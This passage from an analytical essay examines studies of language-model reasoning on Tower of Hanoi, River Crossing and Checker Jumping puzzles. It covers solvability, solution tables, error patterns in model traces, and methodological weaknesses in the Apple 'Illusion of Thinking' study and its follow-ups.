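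Pushkin and Abbé compared one long answer with one step per call on both Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Every prompt included a direct strategy. Single steps generally worked better, but on Checker Jumping the errors clustered on a few hard steps. On those steps, a model often gave the same wrong answer each time, so voting among its answers could not correct it. With twelve checkers of each colour, o4-mini never solved the puzzle one step at a time, and voting raised its success rate only to 16%. Also having the model predict several moves ahead and combining the overlapping predictions raised the rate to 56%.

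In most of these errors, the model chose a good move but then miscopied the board, for example by leaving one R out of a long row of Rs. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the checkers, as Tower of Hanoi numbers its disks, might help. Because these mistakes are systematic, purely random error does not explain them, but they are also weak evidence that the model cannot follow the rule.

The newest model in these four studies is GPT-5.2, so we cannot learn from them how many disks the leading models of late 2026 can handle in one answer. A newer OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem. This makes it much harder to argue from mistakes in long move lists that models of this kind generally do not reason, though it does not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned well about disks.

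## Why did models do better at Tower of Hanoi than at River Crossing?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, almost always solved five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, often going wrong by move 4. This is partly because a simple rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires the player to look ahead and check where everyone is after each trip. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had also seen few River Crossing examples in training. That is possible, but the three-pair version is an old and widely published puzzle. At least two other models have since done better at River Crossing than at Tower of Hanoi, so the contrast doesn't hold for all reasoning models.

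Small errors adding up over a long answer cannot explain the gap. If half of a model's attempts go wrong by move 100, its error rate is about 0.7% per move, compared with about 16% if half go wrong by move 4.

### Eight, ten and twelve disks

Shojaee and colleagues also found that models were inconsistent within Tower of Hanoi, sometimes failing before move 50 with twelve disks but getting past move 100 with ten. The researchers expected a model following an algorithm to fail at a similar point each time, and they conclude that models apply what they have learned inconsistently across puzzle sizes.

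Chance could produce this result. Suppose a model has the same small chance of error on each move at both sizes, and half of its attempts fail by move 100. About 29% of its attempts will then fail before move 50, so among 25 answers at each size we should expect several early failures and several long runs.

The model usually made its first mistake around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, but around move 100 with ten. Yet the first 255 moves of the shortest solution are identical for eight, ten and twelve disks. The ten-disk solution begins by moving the top eight disks to the third peg, and the twelve-disk solution begins with the whole ten-disk solution. The early moves of the eight-disk puzzle therefore cannot have been harder. Either the model approached the two puzzles differently, or 25 answers were too few to give a reliable figure.

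### Rules and search

A player can solve Tower of Hanoi without planning. On every odd-numbered move, the player moves the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed cycle, whose direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Lawsen argues that the number of moves measures how many steps a model must carry out rather than how hard the problem is to solve. Each move in Tower of Hanoi is trivial to decide, so a model could make over a hundred of them correctly and still struggle with a shorter puzzle that needs planning. Lawsen compares Tower of Hanoi with Blocks World, but the argument applies at least as well to River Crossing.

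Shojaee and colleagues reply that River Crossing may involve more choices per move in general, but not at the small sizes where models fail. They point out that River Crossing with three pairs has a vastly smaller search space than Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

They are right about the sizes. Eight disks can stand in 3^8 = 6,561 legal arrangements. Three pairs and a boat have only 2^7 = 128 arrangements, and most of those are unsafe. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, sorts the safe ones into three types, described here with actors and agents in place of wives and husbands:

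- All the agents are on the left bank, and the actors can be anywhere (8 arrangements).
- All the agents are on the right bank, and the actors can be anywhere (8 arrangements).
- There are agents on both banks, and every actor is with their own agent (6 arrangements).

With the boat on either side, that makes 44 positions, or 20 if we ignore which pair is which. But the size of a search space matters only if a model has to search it, and a model that knows the Tower of Hanoi rule does not. The reply is more useful for showing that Claude cannot have failed because River Crossing takes too much searching, since 64,000 tokens is ample room to work through 20 positions.

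This is Efimova's solution for three pairs, with actors as a1 to a3 and their agents as A1 to A3:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1, a2 → | a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2 |
| 2 | ← a2 | a2, a3, A1, A2, A3 | a1 |
| 3 | a2, a3 → | A1, A2, A3 | a1, a2, a3 |
| 4 | ← a1 | a1, A1, A2, A3 | a2, a3 |
| 5 | A2, A3 → | a1, A1 | a2, a3, A2, A3 |
| 6 | ← a3, A3 | a1, a3, A1, A3 | a2, A2 |
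| 7 | A1, A3 → | a1, a3 | a2, A1, A2, A3 |
| 8 | ← a2 | a1, a2, a3 | A1, A2, A3 |
| 9 | a1, a3 → | a2 | a1, a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 10 | ← a1 | a1, a2 | a3, A1, A2, A3 |
| 11 | a1, a2 → | empty | everyone |

The hard step is crossing 6, because sending a whole pair back seems to undo progress. Every solution needs a step like this. Claude usually made its mistakes before reaching it.

The errors were also illegal moves, which poor planning does not directly cause. The people who have just crossed can always row back, so there is always a legal move. A player who plans badly but checks each move properly will repeat positions without breaking a rule. Checking a move is harder than in Tower of Hanoi, where the player only has to compare two disks. After crossing 2 above, there are fifteen possible boatloads of one or two people from the left bank, and only four are safe. A model that has found no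 solution may still write out moves without checking them, so a failed search could indirectly lead to illegal moves.

### A wrong answer with two pairs

The appendix to "The Illusion of Thinking" includes a trace in which Claude gets the rule wrong with only two pairs. Claude first sends both actors across, then abandons the attempt because an actor who went back would supposedly meet the other agent without their own, although both agents are on that bank. It next sends both agents across and correctly finds that this leads nowhere. Then it sends a1 and A1 across and brings A1 back, which is safe, but rejects the position because a2 is with A1 "without A2", even though A2 is there too. Claude makes the same mistake with the pairs swapped.

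Finally it lists everyone's position after each move and settles on this answer:

1. a1 and A1 cross.
2. A1 returns.
3. a2 and A2 cross.
4. A2 returns.
5. A1 and A2 cross.

The third crossing breaks the rule because it leaves a1 on the right bank with A2 while A1 is on the left. The researchers' note on the trace places the violation on the left bank, but Claude's list of positions shows it on the right. Claude does not detect the violation and marks the answer correct. Swapping crossings 3 and 5 would have made the answer correct.

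The printed prompt illustrates the answer format with a list of moves that happens to be a valid solution for two actors and two agents. With the numbers 1 and 2 exchanged, the list matches Claude's answer, except that Claude swapped crossings 3 and 5. If this run used the printed prompt, Claude was given a correct answer. However, the two-disk trace discussed earlier gives some reason to doubt that the models always received the printed prompts.

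This is one trace, chosen to illustrate failure, so we can't use it to estimate how often Claude failed with two pairs. It does support the researchers' suggestion that models have trouble checking constraints while they plan, because Claude made four mistakes about who was standing next to whom even though it had very little to search.

### Were there too few examples?

Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so models may not have encountered or memorised many of them. More generally, they think a model's success depends more on the solution patterns it learned in training than on how complex a puzzle is.

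However, three pairs with a two-person boat is the classic form of the puzzle. According to Efimova, it first appeared around the year 800, in a collection by the scholar Alcuin. Later versions have jealous husbands in place of agents. Pressman and Singmaster (2016), in *The jealous husbands and The missionaries and cannibals*, call the three-pair version the classical problem and give its minimum as 11 crossings. The version with actors and agents was also online years before the Apple study. The Aperiodical's *A more equitable statement of the jealous husbands puzzle* (2016) has three actors, three agents and a two-person boat, in nearly the same words as the Apple prompt, including the agents' worry that rivals will "poach their client".

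Larger cases are online too. BookofProofs' *Five Jealous Husbands* copies a puzzle by the English puzzle writer Henry Dudeney. It has five couples and a three-person boat, which is the largest case in the revised Apple study.

This evidence doesn't show how often the puzzle occurs in Claude's training data, which Anthropic has not published. Tower of Hanoi is probably much more common, since it is a standard programming exercise. Many web pages about river crossing also use missionaries and cannibals, who do not come in pairs. Efimova proves that any solution to that version can be turned into a solution for couples, but the solver has to work out who is who at each step, which is where Claude went wrong in the two-pair trace. So a weaker form of the conjecture, that models have had less practice with River Crossing, may well be right. But a shortage of larger examples cannot by itself explain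 failure on the three-pair puzzle.

### The impossible puzzles

In the first version of the study, the researchers kept the boat's capacity at three people as they added pairs. With six or more pairs, the puzzle has no solution, as Lawsen pointed out.

The reason follows from Efimova's three types of safe position. At some point there must be agents on both banks, with everyone beside their partner. A three-person boat can bring at most three agents across to reach such a position, so there are at most three pairs on the right bank. Someone has to bring the boat back, and only a complete pair can do so without breaking the rule or undoing the last step. That leaves at most two pairs. The next trip can take another pair over, which gains nothing, or all the remaining agents, if there are no more than three. With two agents already across, that makes at most five, so a sixth can never cross.

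Shojaee and colleagues say they dropped these cases because the best boat size becomes four from six pairs onward, which changes the problem's structure and makes it "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". This explanation understates the problem, because the puzzles had no solution. The researchers are right, though, that their main River Crossing result still holds, because most models had already collapsed at three pairs.

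The solvable puzzles do not get steadily longer, because the boat grows at four pairs:

| Pairs | People in the boat | Fewest crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

The paper describes the number of crossings as growing almost in proportion to the number of pairs, which is not true between three and five pairs. A model that did equally badly at all three sizes would be failing on puzzles of about the same length, so these results are weak evidence of how performance changes as River Crossing gets bigger.

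### One hundred pairs

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles, with ten trials in each setting. They used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, and Gemini reliably solved the one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

That puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Partners always stay together, so the safety rule never restricts a move. Each round trip moves one pair, and the last trip moves two, which gives 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. Gemini's success shows that it could write nearly 200 correct moves when a simple pattern produced them, but it is weak evidence about the constrained puzzles that Claude failed.

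The smaller puzzles are more informative. Gemini had little trouble with a two-person boat, for which the puzzle is solvable with at most three pairs. If these trials included three pairs, Gemini solved the same puzzle that Claude failed. It succeeded least often, and used the most tokens, with four and five pairs and a three-person boat. Khan and colleagues also found that o4-mini failed with five pairs when it had no tools.

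Dellibarda Varela and colleagues attribute the peak at five pairs to its position on a boundary. They argue that smaller puzzles have solutions that are easy to find, and that larger puzzles with the same boat have more solutions. The second claim is wrong, because their own solvability condition implies that the larger puzzles have no solutions. A simpler explanation is that the boat is barely big enough for five pairs.

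The Spanish study mentioned earlier tested Gemini on Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so each answer was shorter, and they started each request from the position the last one had reached. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks, no better than the models in the Apple study. The researchers did not use the voting that helped Meyerson and colleagues reach twenty disks.

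The researchers then had two instances of the model take turns, and performance got worse, with problems starting at four disks. In most trials the pair moved disks back and forth without breaking any rules but never reached the goal. That is a failure of planning, whereas Claude's River Crossing answers failed because they broke the rules.

### Newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen et al., 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including River Crossing and Tower of Hanoi. In River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro stayed reliable as the difficulty rose, while the other four, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed. In Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the two easiest levels, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro therefore did better at River Crossing than at Tower of Hanoi,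 the reverse of Claude's result in the Apple study.

The study has serious weaknesses. Utsho and colleagues do not report how many times they ran each puzzle, and they describe the difficulty levels only vaguely, without giving the number of disks, pairs or places in the boat. A "level 4" River Crossing puzzle might be an easy one with a four-person boat. Their published checking procedure for Checker Jumping accepts jumps over a checker of the same colour, which their own rules forbid. The River Crossing procedure does not have this fault, so the success of GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro is probably real, but we cannot tell whether either model solved the three-pair puzzle that Claude failed.
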